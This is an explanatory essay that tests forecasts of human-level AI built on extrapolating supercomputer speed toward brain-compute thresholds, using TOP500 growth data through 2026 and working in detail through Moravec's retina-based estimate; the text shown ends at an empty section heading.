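# Can the growth of supercomputer performance predict when machines match human cognition?

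## How the extrapolation works

The world's fastest computers have gained speed at a fairly regular pace for decades, and researchers have made rough estimates of how much computing a human brain does. Extending the trend in computer speed until it reaches one of these estimates gives a date. Forecasters have made many versions of this calculation, most of them since the 1980s, and several have offered the date as a prediction of when machines will think as well as people.

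Forecasters start with a growth trend, which consists of computers' current speed and the factor by which it grows each year. They use this trend to estimate when computers will reach a brain threshold, the computing speed they take to equal one human brain. They then claim that a machine at the threshold will think like a person, either immediately or after a short delay while programmers catch up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) described the belief that the raw computing power of a single computer would reach that of a brain within 20 to 30 years, and that software would "not lag far behind".

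These steps depend on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can measure the growth trend. The brain threshold rests on anatomy and a good deal of guesswork about which parts matter. The claim about thinking concerns software, so speed measurements can't test it. A missed date therefore doesn't show which step failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) traces this style of forecast to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 projected an "intelligent machine" for 1993, give or take ten years. Good started from an estimate that the brain has about 10^12 neurons and assumed that components would keep shrinking. No such machine existed by 2003, the end of his range, but because he started from a neuron count rather than a speed, we can learn little from the miss about where he went wrong.

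### Units and precision

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as some digits and an exponent. The amount of work in a computation is counted in FLOP, and a machine's speed is the number it does each second, written FLOP/s. For example, according to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a small image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture, so classifying ten pictures a second, about the rate at which people recognise images, takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

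A gigaflop/s is 10^9 FLOP/s (a one followed by nine zeros). Each larger unit is a thousand times the previous one, so a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18. The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, ranked first on the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026).

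That figure applies to 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. A 16-bit number carries about three and, in the standard format, cannot exceed 65,504, a limit the computer scientist Jack Dongarra pointed out, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip designed for them performs many more operations per second. Most simulation in physics and chemistry needs 64-bit accuracy. Machine learning gets good results with 32 bits or fewer, according to the website of HPL-MxP, a benchmark that lets machines do most of a Linpack-like calculation in shorter numbers and then refine the answer.

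The same machine can thus have two very different speeds. In the results that TOP500 (2026) published in June, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.809 exaflop/s on Linpack and 16.7 on HPL-MxP. LineShine, which has no special hardware for short numbers, reached 2.198 on Linpack but only 7.92 on HPL-MxP, ranking first on the former and fourth on the latter. The mixed-precision score also depends on how short the numbers are. Lockwood, in *HPL MxP*, notes that going from 16 to 8 bits in the main part of the calculation roughly doubles the score for the same problem, and the benchmark's rules now forbid anything below 16.

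A brain threshold in FLOP/s has no natural number of bits attached, which makes it hard to compare with supercomputer speeds. The problem is growing. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) observe in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that chip designers now get much of their improvement from shorter numbers, and that Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell chips lowered 64-bit performance. A trend line in 64-bit speed can therefore flatten while the hardware that AI developers use keeps improving. Official totals are also hard to compare. Global Times (2026), in *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world, leads two global benchmarks*, reported 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" for China. Taken at face value, that would equal nearly 1,200 LineShines, but the article warned that this figure and the TOP500's rest on different measures.

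### The crossing date

Suppose a machine's speed multiplies by the same growth factor every year. After *t* years the speed is the present speed times the growth factor to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives the wait:

years = log(threshold / present speed) / log(growth factor)

If the present speed is 10^15 FLOP/s and the threshold is 10^18, speed must grow by a factor of 1,000. The wait in years is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000, which is 3, divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. If speed grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, the wait is 3 / 0.279, or about 11 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, the wait is 3 / 0.146, or about 20 years.

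The predicted date depends weakly on the threshold. A tenfold error moves it by only 3.6 years at the faster growth rate and 6.8 at the slower, so forecasters with very different views of the brain can still predict dates within a few decades of each other. Using El Capitan's mixed-precision speed instead of its 64-bit speed, a factor of 9.2, has nearly the same effect. An error in the growth rate matters more, because the formula divides the whole gap between current performance and the threshold by that rate, and the effect increases with the size of the gap.

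For example, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, applied the formula to computing speed per dollar instead of the speed of one machine in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017). Because of uncertainties, the answer ranged from -14 to 41 years, where a negative number means that the crossing has already happened. Both ends of that range use the slower of the two growth factors the group considered, 1.16 a year. With the faster factor, 1.78, the upper end falls from 41 years to between 10 and 11.

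The extrapolation assumes that the growth factor stays constant. If it starts at 1.9 and drops to 1.4 after five years, the 11-year wait in the example becomes 16 years. If growth follows an S-curve, looking exponential at first and then levelling off, and the ceiling is below the threshold, performance never reaches the threshold. The formula cannot be used to predict either slowdown because it bases future growth only on the past rate.

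### Hardware parity and human-level performance

The formula gives a date for hardware parity, when a machine reaches the brain threshold, regardless of what it can do. This differs from human-level performance, which means doing the range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as they do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, uses the name "hardware parity" for the arguments of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI to follow once ordinary hardware matched the brain. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it.

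Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the performance of AI programs tends to improve as fast as researchers get better machines. If so, hardware limits progress, and software improves along with it. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, treated hardware growth separately. He assumed that supercomputers had about 1 percent of a brain's raw power and that their speed would grow a thousandfold per decade. At that rate, the fastest machines would have reached one "brain power" around 2013, and he predicted 10,000 by 2031. He called this sort of prediction trivial, unlike predicting unexpected scientific breakthroughs, which is hard by definition.

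Supercomputers have already passed several of the predicted thresholds, so the link between speed and thought has had some testing. Kurzweil held that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the function of every brain region, and about 10^19 to emulate the brain in more detail. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) compared these numbers with the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and concluded that the hardware had arrived by December 2021. That conclusion holds only for the lower threshold. Fugaku's Linpack speed of 442 petaflop/s is 44 times that threshold, yet Fugaku did not think like a person. The higher threshold is more than 20 times Fugaku's speed.

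Grace (2015) ran a similar check on Moravec's threshold in AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. At the prices she found, in about 2009 brain-equivalent hardware would have become cheaper than a worker who costs $100 an hour. If the threshold and the prices were right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". That revolution hasn't happened, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The threshold may have been too low, or speed may never have been enough. A missed parity date doesn't show which, although it does count against anyone who believes both that the threshold is right and that speed is enough.

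Parity may not be necessary either. AI Impacts points out that better software can make up for worse hardware, so human-level AI could arrive before the hardware matches a brain. Carlsmith makes a related point by comparing the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You can try to work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, though that number need not be the smallest that would do. But the question of how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge has no clear answer until someone specifies in what respect they should be equivalent. Carlsmith therefore claims only that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

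A Linpack score cannot show whether a machine matches human cognition, so human-level performance needs a separate test of what the machine does. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that the amount of computing put into a system does not determine what the system can do. They consider the step from brain-equivalent computing to general intelligence "assumed rather than demonstrated".

Choosing a test for human-level cognition is difficult. Kurzweil tied his date of 2029 to a conversation test, which Shah and colleagues describe: three judges each spend two hours interviewing the machine and each of three people, and the machine passes if at least two judges take it for human. Other researchers have adapted psychological test batteries that cover ten areas of human cognition. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent on one such scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and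 that long-term memory was among the weak areas. The wording of the target can change a forecast more than any disagreement about chips. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

### Four quantities that forecasts mix

"Computing power" can mean at least four things in these forecasts, and they do not grow together.

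The TOP500 records the speed of the fastest machine in FLOP/s. Extrapolating that speed shows when some government or company could own a machine at the threshold. Rising budgets buy bigger machines, so this speed can grow faster than the underlying technology. That extra growth ends when budgets stop rising.

If machines are to compete with human workers, the price of a given computing speed matters. AI Impacts assumed that a person costs $100 an hour and that hardware runs day and night for about three years, which allows $2.6 million for hardware equivalent to one brain. The predicted date depends on which prices the forecaster extrapolates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked when a $1 million project could buy enough hardware to emulate a brain. As AI Impacts reports, retail prices gave them a date between 2019 and 2044, while supercomputer prices gave one between 2042 and 2087. The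 amount of computing a brain requires is at least as large a source of uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) priced a brain's equivalent in FLOP/s at between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour.

Hutter's sentence about "a single computer" makes it easy to overlook which kind of machine he means. He assumes that speed doubles every 18 months and puts the brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Counting back 20 to 30 years from there gives a starting speed between about 10^9 and 10^12 FLOP/s, which is typical of a desktop computer and far below a supercomputer. *AI timelines on the precipice*, a recent forum post, specifies the machines and gives a date for each kind. It predicts that the fastest supercomputers will match the brain between 2031 and 2033, and that ordinary machine-learning hardware, which it puts 10,000 times behind, will do so in roughly 2077. The second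 date looks doubtful because a lag of some 45 years for a factor of 10,000 implies a growth factor of only about 1.2 a year, whereas a factor of 1.4 would give a lag of 27 years.

Another quantity is the compute needed to run a trained system, also measured in FLOP/s. A brain threshold refers to this quantity because it compares a working machine with a working brain.

Training compute is the total amount of computation used to produce a system, measured in FLOP, whereas the speed at which a system runs is measured in FLOP/s. Training compute can be enormous even when running the finished system takes little compute, because training means running the system over and over. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games. A system that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and has to practise for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, before it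 performs well would need 10^24 FLOP of training. A machine exactly at hardware parity could run the finished system but would need those 32 years to train it, while a machine a thousand times faster could train it in under 12 days if the work divides up well. Carlsmith adds that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A forecast based on training compute therefore accounts for part of the software problem, which proponents of the older forecasts had to argue was not an obstacle.

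### The cases

Six forecasts, or families of forecasts, are definite enough to check. Moravec estimated the computing power of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. Kurzweil charted supercomputer speeds. Supercomputing experts predicted the year of the first exaflop machine, which tests the growth trend without needing an estimate of the brain's computing power. Neuroscientists and engineers simulated brain tissue on the largest machines and extrapolated to a whole human brain. AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how fast they move information instead of how fast they do arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on training compute. Together, the forecasts cover all four quantities and several ways of setting the threshold. They are not a random sample of predictions about AI, because the list excludes vague forecasts like Good's,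 so they can't be used to estimate how often such predictions succeed.

The same questions apply to each forecast: which trend the forecaster extended, where the threshold came from, what date resulted, and what had happened by then. The record of AI since 2019 provides a further check that extends beyond the TOP500. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since the list began in 1993, while vast amounts of computing hardware went into data centres for AI.

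## The TOP500 record, 1993 to 2026

The TOP500 is the longest consistent record of supercomputer speed, so it is the obvious place to check the growth trend in these forecasts. It grew out of a conference series in Mannheim, Germany, where Hans Meuer presented counts of the world's supercomputers. In the mid-1980s he could count whatever a handful of manufacturers sold as supercomputers. According to *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), a simple count no longer meant much after smaller machines and new parallel designs came onto the market. Meuer and Erich Strohmaier decided to rank machines by speed instead. They chose 500 places because earlier studies had convinced them that they could find at least that many.

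### How a machine gets on the list

A machine's operators run Linpack on it and submit the result. Linpack solves a dense set of equations, meaning that nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The operators choose the number of equations, and the best results usually come from problems that fill the machine's memory. A formula gives the number of floating-point operations from the size of the problem, and the rules forbid shortcuts that would solve the equations with fewer operations. The trend therefore leaves out gains from better algorithms, which a forecaster of AI also needs to know about.

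This speed is the machine's measured performance, or Rmax. The list also gives peak performance, or Rpeak, the hardware's theoretical maximum. The gap between them varies a lot. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June, LineShine reached 80 percent of its peak, El Capitan 64 percent, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, 51 percent. A ranking by peak performance would put El Capitan first, with 2.821 exaflop/s to LineShine's 2.736. A chart that mixes measured and peak figures can show a near doubling that never happened. The editors insisted on measured results to keep out "unsubstantiated and often outlandish" estimates, some for machines that did not exist.

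Linpack is only one program, and most scientific software runs more slowly. To see whether this distorts the trend, Strohmaier and colleagues compared the top-ranked machine's Linpack speed with the speeds of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing on large machines. Between 1993 and 2014, the winning programs averaged about half the top machine's Linpack speed. Their speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, compared with 1.89 for the top machine. These similar growth rates are better evidence that Linpack gives a fair picture of the trend than the 0.99 correlation the researchers also report. Almost any two quantities that grow exponentially for 20 years will correlate about that well.

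Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and some large companies see no reason to take part. In *Green HPC* (2024), Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues point out that owners test their own machines and report the results with almost no independent checks.

### Growth by era

Analysts usually plot the speed of the first-place machine, the speed of the 500th-place machine and the combined speed of all 500. The 500th-place speed is the minimum for getting on the list, so it reflects the more ordinary supercomputers that universities and companies buy. *Exponential Technologies* (2025), a set of slides by TOP500 editor Horst Simon, gives the June 1993 values as 59.7 gigaflop/s for first place, 0.422 gigaflop/s for 500th place and 1,170 gigaflop/s for all 500 combined. By November 2026 the first-place speed had grown by a factor of about 37 million, the 500th-place speed by about 7 million and the combined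 speed by about 17 million.

The annual growth factor is the total growth raised to the power of one over the number of years. Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took first place in November 2012 with 17.59 petaflop/s. That was 19.4 years after the first list:

growth factor = (17.59 × 10^15 / 59.7 × 10^9)^(1/19.4) = 1.91

Speed rose by a factor of 125 in the 14 years from Titan to LineShine, which is a factor of 1.41 per year (the 14th root of 125). The table uses the same calculation for the other series, except for 500th place before 2015, where it uses the growth rates the editors fitted to their own data.

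| Series | Period | Start | End | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | June 1993 to November 2012 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 17.59 petaflop/s | 1.91 |
| First place | November 2012 to November 2026 | 17.59 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.41 |
| Sum | June 1993 to November 2013 | 1.17 teraflop/s | 250 petaflop/s | 1.82 |
| Sum | November 2013 to November 2026 | 250 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.40 |
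| 500th place | 1994 to 2008 | | | 1.90 (editors' fit) |
| 500th place | 2008 to 2015 | | | 1.55 (editors' fit) |
| 500th place | June 2015 to November 2026 | 165.1 teraflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 1.28 |

Titan is a convenient place to divide the first series, although growth continued after it. Seven months later the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.86 petaflop/s, nearly double Titan's speed, and it was still first in November 2015. Dividing the series at Tianhe-2 instead gives factors of 1.94 and 1.36, so the choice of dividing point makes little difference.

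Growth slowed first at the bottom of the list. TOP500's June *Highlights* (2015) dated the change in 500th place to 2008. Growth in the sum stayed strong for another five years because a few very large machines, installed up to June 2013, offset the slower growth lower down. The sum then rose from 250 petaflop/s in November 2013 to 308 a year later, according to eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2014). That is an increase of 23 percent, compared with an average of 82 percent a year until then. Benhari and colleagues also place the break in the second half of 2013. HPCwire (2015) put growth in the average machine's speed since 2013 at about 55 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with the published sums, which grew by about 27 percent a year between November 2013 and June 2015.

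Researchers also disagree about whether the slower growth still keeps up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The editors took the law to mean growth by a factor of 1.59 a year, a doubling every 18 months, and found that growth at 500th place was slightly below that rate after 2008. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance since 2013 has followed Moore's law exactly, but it assumes a doubling every two years, or a factor of 1.41 a year. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the different doubling periods.

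Growth since the break has been uneven. In their 2024 analysis, Benhari and colleagues compared lists four years apart. First place grew 4.24 times from 2014 to 2018 and 7.68 times from 2018 to 2022, or about 1.4 and then 1.7 times a year. Over the same two periods, growth for all 500 machines together fell from about 1.5 to 1.4 times a year, so from 2018 to 2022 the top of the list was pulling away from the rest. Growth in first place then slowed again. Frontier, another Oak Ridge machine, led in 2023 with 1.194 exaflop/s, and growth from there to LineShine was only about 1.2 times a year. The factor of 1.4 is therefore an average of faster and slower periods, and a forecast based on just four or five years of data could have been far too high or far too low.

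Differences in growth rate compound over the years. If the top speed had kept growing by a factor of 1.91 a year after Titan, the fastest machine in November 2026 would run at about 154 exaflop/s, 70 times the speed of LineShine. A forecaster using that rate in 2012 would have expected a machine as fast as LineShine in the spring of 2020.

### What drove the growth

A supercomputer can get faster because its chips improve or because it has more of them. Strohmaier and colleagues separated these effects for machines without special processors. Speed per processor socket, the fitting that holds one chip, grew steadily by a factor of 1.45 a year. The number of sockets in a new machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 and only 1.07 afterwards. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.87 a year before 2008, close to the recorded 1.91, and 1.55 a year after it, which matches the recorded growth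 in performance at 500th place. Growth therefore slowed because buyers added chips less quickly, while the chips kept improving at the same pace. The overall trend reflected larger purchases as well as better chip technology.

Electricity is one likely reason buyers held back. According to an article on the TOP500 website, an owner whose machine has outgrown its facility can build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware, or send some of the work to a cloud provider. Other researchers, whose work Benhari and colleagues summarise, blame the end of Dennard scaling, the older pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. The two explanations are compatible, since a fixed power supply can run fewer chips if each needs more power.

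Accelerators, chips that do many simple operations in parallel, gave the fastest machines another boost. Titan got much of its speed from them. In June 2015, 90 of the 500 machines had accelerators, and by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 291 did. Benhari and colleagues linked the faster growth at the top after 2018 to the arrival of accelerators, and found that machines with them were about ten times as energy-efficient as those without. The gap can be much smaller, though. LineShine, a later machine without accelerators, performs 52 billion operations per second for each watt, against 61 billion for El Capitan.

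The electricity figures show how much of the growth came from bigger machines. Titan drew 8.21 megawatts while running Linpack, and LineShine draws 42.2. Power use therefore rose about 5.1 times and speed per watt about 24 times, which together account for the 125-fold increase in speed. The timing was uneven. Summit, which led the list in June 2018, was seven times as fast as Titan on nearly the same power, 8.8 megawatts, as Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, reported. From Summit to LineShine, power rose 4.8 times and speed per watt only 3.7 times. (El Capitan, the fastest American machine, did better, with 3.4 times Summit's power and 4.4 times its efficiency.)

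Some of these gains would be easier to repeat than others. A buyer can switch from ordinary processors to accelerators only once, and eight of the ten fastest machines already have them. Efficiency can keep improving, and it is the only source of growth that doesn't need a larger power supply. HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni, uses 6 percent more power than Titan did and runs 32 times as fast. That implies growth by a factor of about 1.3 a year from better hardware alone. But efficiency gains have slowed recently. The most efficient listed machine went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, then only to 73.3 billion in June 2026. This may be partly because chip designers have turned towards shorter numbers, while the list measures efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic.

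Larger budgets and power supplies could add to this growth for a while. Another fivefold increase in power would take the top machine to about 217 megawatts. Simon puts the typical data centre of a hyperscaler, a very large cloud computing company, at 50 to 200 megawatts, so engineers could probably build such a machine if someone paid for it. He also quotes a market estimate of more than 30 exascale machines worth over $12 billion in total, or roughly $400 million each. A further fivefold increase would require about a gigawatt. By Simon's rough estimate, the entire TOP500 used that much in 2025, including storage and other infrastructure, although another of his slides gives 4.6 gigawatts.

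### The 2026 lists

The combined performance of the TOP500 machines rose by 25 percent in the six months to June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, and LineShine alone contributed nearly three fifths of the increase. In November it rose by only 4.4 percent, to 19.57 exaflop/s. The top ten stayed the same, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) noted that none of those machines had improved its score. The fastest of the 27 new machines was a South Korean system in 12th place, with 342.6 petaflop/s. Speeds rose more further down the list, by 12 percent in 50th place and 7.3 percent in 500th place.

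ITPro reports that the organisers think growth has "shifted toward AI factories", a name for the largest AI data centres, and not that technology has stalled. They say hyperscalers are buying so much hardware that memory and other components have become hard to get, and they estimate that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They also say that the current round of installations is mature, and that the next change at the top depends on when the next generation of large machines is ready. This second explanation may account for part of the lull. The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024) had already described a cycle of about three years in supercomputing, with costlier machines staying in use for longer, so a single quiet list is weak evidence of a lasting change.

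But the number of new machines on each list has been falling for much longer. Until 2012 about 190 entered each list. Benhari and colleagues found that since 2020 it has settled at around 100 a year, or 50 a list, and The Next Platform counted 45 in November 2025. At 190 a list, newcomers would replace all 500 machines in about 16 months, but at 27 they would take more than nine years. Slow replacement leaves more old hardware on the list, which holds down the list's total performance and that of the 500th machine even when new chips improve as fast as before. The AI boom may well explain the drop from 45 to 27, but most of the decline came earlier.

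### Machines missing from the list

The list ranks only machines whose owners chose to submit a result, so it can miss some of the fastest. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) stated that China was known to have several exascale-class machines but no longer took part. China's LineShine was unlisted until it appeared in first place, and the TOP500 organisers noted in November 2026 that no other large Chinese machine had been reported. China had 61 machines on the list in November 2014 and 30 in June 2026, the latter by the count in the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China's entries have therefore fallen by 70 percent since 2014, but its number of supercomputers probably has not, given that it holds first place.

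American machines are missing too. According to The Next Platform, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois does not submit results, though such centres may still run Linpack when they test a new machine. A larger gap comes from the large cloud companies, most of whose machines are absent, although Microsoft entered Eagle, now in seventh place. Benhari and colleagues judge that the list was fairly complete at first and has become less so over the past ten years. If so, part of the measured slowdown comes from falling coverage.

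Missing machines affect the three series differently. First place is a lower limit on the speed of the world's fastest computer, and a single submission can raise it at once, as LineShine did. Even so, counting unlisted supercomputers is unlikely to return first place to the old trend. That would take a machine 70 times as fast as LineShine in 64-bit arithmetic, and insideHPC describes the Chinese machines as exascale-class, which suggests that none is that fast. The sum is affected more, because every missing machine lowers it.

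Computing capacity can also grow quickly in forms that Linpack doesn't measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation cited by the TOP500's organisers, estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, far faster than the combined performance of the TOP500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AI chips mostly use lower-precision numbers than Linpack does. Epoch AI's evidence also differs in kind from the TOP500's. Simon explains that its data on individual AI supercomputers come from company announcements, news searches and theoretical chip speeds, and he compares this to the lists of the 1980s that came before the TOP500.

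The growth of AI data centres can't explain the earlier slowdowns, though. Performance growth slowed for the 500th-ranked machine in 2008 and for the list's combined total in 2013, years before AI companies began buying hardware on today's scale. A forecaster who expected supercomputer performance to keep multiplying by 1.9 each year would have been wrong even without the AI boom.

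## Moravec's forecast from the retina

I. J. Good made several forecasts of when an intelligent machine would arrive before he settled on the early 1990s. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found a 1959 report in which Good expected a useful artificial brain to take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he projected 1993, about 15 years later than his 1962 guess. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) also gives 1993 for this projection, while Muehlhauser gives 1994.

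In 1962 Good suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more on one with the latent intelligence of a baby, which people could educate. This assumes that a cleverer brain mostly needs more of the same parts. Moravec made a similar assumption, but he started from the retina and gave a computing speed that later readers could check.

### Moravec's earlier thresholds

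Moravec began estimating the brain's speed in the early 1970s, while working on robot vision. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the laboratory's computer was far too slow to process a pair of stereo images in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that researchers lacked the theory. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated the brain's speed at about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers' machines then ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), a million times slower.

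In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued that the electronics industry could close this gap in ten years and that, if software kept pace, machines that thought as well as people would then begin to appear. The hardware forecast failed. In the mid-1980s AI researchers still used computers that ran at about 1 MIPS, and even the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer, performed only about 10^9 operations per second. Moravec had estimated what a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve, but nobody funded one.

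Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) raised the threshold to 10^13. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In *The Universal Robot* he restated this estimate as one Cray 2 to do the work of a retina and ten thousand to do the work of a brain.

### The 1998 derivation

Moravec chose the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because engineers had written programs that did a similar job for robots. The retina sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, indicating whether the light there differs from its surroundings (an edge) or has changed over time (motion). Moravec took this to be a million detections per image, at about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching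 the retina would take:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

He then put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate for the brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't the same as a FLOP, and processors differ in how much work they do per instruction. Moravec took his MIPS ratings from standard benchmarks, which he said usually agreed to within a factor of two. Treating 10^14 instructions as 10^14 FLOP therefore adds some error, though probably less than extrapolating from the retina to the brain does.

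In 1988 Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons, which gave a factor of 10,000. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that two small neurons take about the same resources to build as one twice as large, so evolution should maximise useful computation per unit of volume. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on accurate volumes. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball a little over two centimetres across, which gives it an area of about 11 square centimetres. At his thickness, the brain would have only about 2,700 times its volume, and the threshold would fall to roughly 3 × 10^12.

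Scaling by neuron count also gives a lower threshold. Anders Sandberg raised this in the journal's discussion of the paper, to which Hanson (1998) also contributed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Sandberg estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's threshold might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his figures imply that it was ten to a hundred times too large. With the current count of 86 billion neurons, the ratio is 860 and the threshold is just below 10^12.

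Sandberg also doubted that the retina was typical of brain tissue. It is flat and highly regular, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina was unusual but thought his estimate could be either too high or too low as a result. Because vision is so important to survival and the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. But evolution might also have found better designs for tissue that doesn't need to be transparent. He said he would have used another structure if he had known of one with a convincing software equivalent.

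Moravec offered two checks on the total. The first used Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's threshold. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make Kasparov and Deep Blue about equal. But he had no independent measure of it. If the threshold had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

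Moravec's other check used memory. He assumed that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. The brain would then have 100 million megabytes of memory for its 100 million MIPS, the same ratio he found in ordinary computers. Computer buyers settle on that ratio because it suits the tasks they run, so the match is weak evidence about brains. By Moravec's own account, a machine would need both 100 million MIPS and about 100 terabytes of memory to match the brain.

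### Why he waited for cheap machines

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the threshold within a decade. But he didn't expect this to produce a thinking machine. He argued that nobody would use a rare $20 million computer to do what any person can do when physicists needed it for calculations that nothing else could perform. Human-level machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

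This choice of machine greatly affects the forecast date. A $20 million computer costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, so if speed rises in proportion to price, the cheaper machine is about 14 doublings behind. Closing that gap takes about 14 years if speed per dollar doubles every 12 months, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, and 21 years if it doubles every 18 months. A hundredfold error in the estimated speed needed to match the brain would move the date by less, about seven years at the faster rate and ten at the slower.

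Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. Individual AI programs ran at about 500 million instructions per second in 1998, so reaching that speed would take a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings. If each doubling took 12 months, the increase would be complete in about 2016, and if each took 18 months, in about 2024. The computers running those programs cost more than $1,000, so home computers would reach that speed a few years later. His date therefore left room for growth to slow somewhat.

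Moravec knew of the objection that growth would stop, but he thought history contradicted it. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chips were near their limits because their finest details were approaching the wavelength of the light used to print them and the chips would soon give off too much heat. Manufacturers solved these problems, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996. Moravec expected new components, which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they shrink, to take over and perhaps speed up progress again. Manufacturers instead kept improving conventional transistors. Growth continued but slowed, so both the new warnings of an imminent end and Moravec's view that the curve showed "no sign of abatement" were wrong.

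### From hardware to thought

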